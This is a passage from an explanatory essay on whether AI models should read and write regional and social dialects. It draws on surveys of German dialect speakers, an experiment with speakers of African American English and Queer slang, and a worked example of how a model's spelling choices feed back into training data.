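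Both kinds of reply used local spelling and vocabulary, so the speakers were not choosing standard American English. An Irish assistant that followed this pattern could call a linen cupboard a *hot press* but would not address the user as *youse*. Developers deciding what to copy therefore have a reason to treat spelling and vocabulary separately from grammar.

### What speakers want from an assistant

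German dialect speakers make a similar distinction between an assistant that understands them and one that talks like them. *What Do Dialect Speakers Want?* reports an online survey, conducted in autumn 2023, of 327 speakers of German dialects and Low German, a regional language of northern Germany and the eastern Netherlands. Of these respondents, 71% thought an assistant such as Siri or Alexa that understands dialect would be useful, and 48% thought the same of one that answers in dialect. For chatbots, the figures were 52% and 34%.

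About 65% of respondents opposed a standard spelling for their dialect, although 66% write the dialect at least occasionally. Most also rejected spellcheckers. Several said they want their writing to show exactly how people speak where they live, and that a spellchecker would replace it with an arbitrary standardised version. A chatbot that answers in dialect would face the same complaint, because it would have to choose somebody's spelling. The developer could have it copy the spellings in the user's message, but a short message contains few of the words the chatbot would have to use in its answer.

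The 115 activists, respondents who work to preserve their dialect, for instance as teachers or members of dialect societies, were keener than the rest on written dialect replies from both assistants and chatbots. A developer who consults only dialect societies would therefore overestimate the demand for dialect output. Leaving the activists out barely changed the order in which respondents ranked the tools.

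Regional differences mattered just as much. Low German speakers were more supportive of a standard spelling, and of chatbots that reply in the language, than other German and Austrian respondents were. Several spelling systems already exist for Low German, so a developer could choose among them. Swiss respondents were less supportive of a standard spelling, but 87% wanted assistants that understand dialect.

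The questionnaire reached people through social media, mailing lists, word of mouth and dialect societies. This convenience sample over-represents people who care about dialects, so the 48% figure can't be generalized to all German dialect speakers. The gap between understanding and replying is more reliable because the same people answered both questions. Respondents also judged whether a tool would be useful, perhaps to others, rather than whether they would use it themselves.

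In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues (2025) observed what people do as well as what they say. They recruited 498 speakers of AAE and 487 speakers of Queer slang, the words and phrases associated with LGBTQ+ people in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and were asked about easily missed details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An assistant offered help in SAE after one video and in the participant's own variety after the other. For each question, participants could use the assistant's response or work out the answer themselves.

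The researchers had prepared the assistant's lines in advance. Each line combined a friendly phrase with an expression of moderate confidence but left out the answer, so participants had only the wording to judge by. GPT-4 translated the lines into AAE, and the researchers kept the translations that at least four of five checkers recognised as AAE.

Speakers of African American English (AAE) relied more on the assistant that used Standard American English (SAE). They also trusted it more, found it more satisfying and less frustrating, and usually said they preferred it. The difference was only 0.12 standard deviations for reliance and 0.19 for trust, but 0.44 for preference. Queer slang speakers showed no significant difference in trust or preference. They felt more as if they were dealing with somebody when the assistant used slang, but found it more frustrating. According to the paper's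 abstract, they too relied more on the SAE assistant, but that difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

These results are evidence against an assistant using AAE unprompted. They are weaker evidence against copying a user's dialect, because participants never wrote to the assistant and the questions were in SAE. The assistant in effect addressed people in AAE because of who they were. People who write in AAE might react differently to a reply in AAE, especially in a casual conversation. The statistical analysis also covered only the participants who recognised the dialect, about 400 in the AAE group.

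The evidence supports building models that understand as many varieties as possible but are cautious about writing them. Copying a user's script is usually safe, because the user can evidently read it and developers can reliably control which script a model uses. Copying the spelling *aout* is also unlikely to offend a user who has just written it. Grammar and slang that mark membership of a group are riskier to copy, and a model should probably wait until the user asks for them.

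### Whether stigma explains the preference for the standard

One objection to this policy is that AAE speakers may prefer SAE because schools and employers have taught them to look down on AAE. Philosophers call a preference that people have fitted to unfair circumstances an *adaptive preference*. A developer who simply satisfies such a preference treats the result of discrimination as a reason to continue the discrimination.

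Smith and colleagues describe how an assistant could add to the pressure by giving worse answers to messages in AAE. Users would then have an incentive to write to it in SAE, which the paper calls digital code-switching. The developer would see few messages in AAE and might conclude that hardly anyone wants to use AAE.

Some comments in the video experiment fit the objection. One participant thought the AAE assistant sounded like people who "don't know how to speak proper English". Many more praised the SAE assistant for being formal or easy to understand, and those judgments may also reflect beliefs about which English is professional.

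Other participants objected for reasons compatible with respect for AAE. One said the assistant's AAE "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of an AI using AAE, especially if its programmer was not Black. These participants objected to an outsider imitating AAE, and they might object even more strongly if AAE had higher standing.

Smith and colleagues point out that imitation can offend even when the grammar is right, because it is unclear what group a language model could belong to. A model that writes convincing AAE would also make it easier for outsiders to pose as Black Americans online, as Russian disinformation accounts have done. But Smith and colleagues also see harm in refusing to write AAE, since AAE speakers who want replies in their own variety would receive poorer service than SAE speakers.

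The Swiss answers in the German survey offer a rough test of the objection. Dialects have high prestige in Switzerland, so if stigma were the main reason for not wanting dialect replies, Swiss respondents should have been noticeably keener on them. They did want dialect more than other respondents for speech transcription, but the survey reports no such difference for replies from assistants or chatbots. This evidence is weak, because only 46 Swiss people took part and the Swiss often reserve Standard German for writing, but it suggests that people can value a dialect highly and still not want a machine to use it with them.

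Even if stigma did produce the preference, that alone would not justify the assistant in ignoring it. School also shaped SAE speakers' preference for SAE, and nobody proposes to overrule them. A developer who second-guessed only AAE speakers would show them less respect than other users. OpenAI's new policy takes a similar position on users' wishes in general. A passage that Mowshowitz quotes warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants".

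The objection is more persuasive about which options a developer should provide. Participants compared fluent SAE with AAE that some of them found forced, so their choice does not show what they would think of well-written AAE. A developer could improve the model's AAE with help from AAE speakers, offer it as a setting, and see who uses it. Some participants already liked the AAE version, including one who said its answers "felt more like me talking". The default could remain SAE for as long as most AAE speakers prefer it.

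### How output becomes training text

Users publish or send much of what an assistant writes, and developers train later models on some of that text. An output rule therefore changes the usage it was supposed to follow. In the earlier example, an assistant that always wrote A and produced a fifth of new text raised A's share from 70% to 76%.

How much a minority spelling loses depends on the rule. Suppose the other 30% write B, and both groups use the assistant equally. Suppose also that 40% of messages reveal the user's spelling, and that one B writer in ten changes the setting. The share of B in new text is then

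0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × (share of B in the assistant's output)

| Output rule | B in the assistant's output | B in all new text |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0% | 24.0% |
| A, unless the user changes the setting | 3% | 24.6% |
| Copy the user, and write A when unsure | 12% | 26.4% |
| Ask, and everyone answers | 30% | 30.0% |
| Vary with usage | 30% | 30.0% |

The copying rule never overrides a user who has shown a preference for B, but B's share still falls because the assistant writes A whenever it has no evidence of the user's preference. Varying the spelling with usage preserves B's share but often gives individual users the wrong spelling. A developer who wants to serve each user and also preserve the minority spelling would have to collect more evidence about users, for instance by asking once and remembering the answer.

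The loss grows if people adapt to what they read. Suppose the assistant always writes A, and in each round people move halfway from their own habits towards the mixture they see. The share who write B then falls by a tenth each round, from 30% to 27% after one round and to about 14% after seven. These numbers are invented, and spelling habits may change much more slowly. But words can spread quickly. *Delve into* may have done so after ChatGPT's release, though the counts from online news cannot separate text that ChatGPT wrote from text by people who had picked up the phrase.

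Annotators read this text too. If A comes to look more natural to them, they will choose it more often, and a reward model will learn from their choices. A would then be the more common choice in text counts, speaker surveys and preference data. These sources would seem to support the default independently, even though the default had helped to produce their agreement.

Smith and colleagues are more concerned about beliefs than counts. They suggest an assistant that always answers in SAE may strengthen the belief that SAE is the proper way to write, particularly because people tend to trust automated systems too much. They add that nobody yet knows how this affects speakers of other varieties.

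Developers can limit the effect by labelling text that their models produce and excluding it when they measure usage. They can also measure usage in text from before assistants became common, but that text misses changes that speakers have since made for themselves. Learning a form from an assistant does not make it less legitimate, just as learning the older New York pronunciation of *car* at school did not make that pronunciation illegitimate. When speakers really have moved from B to A, a developer has good reason to write A for them, but cannot cite the move as evidence that A was the right default in the first place.
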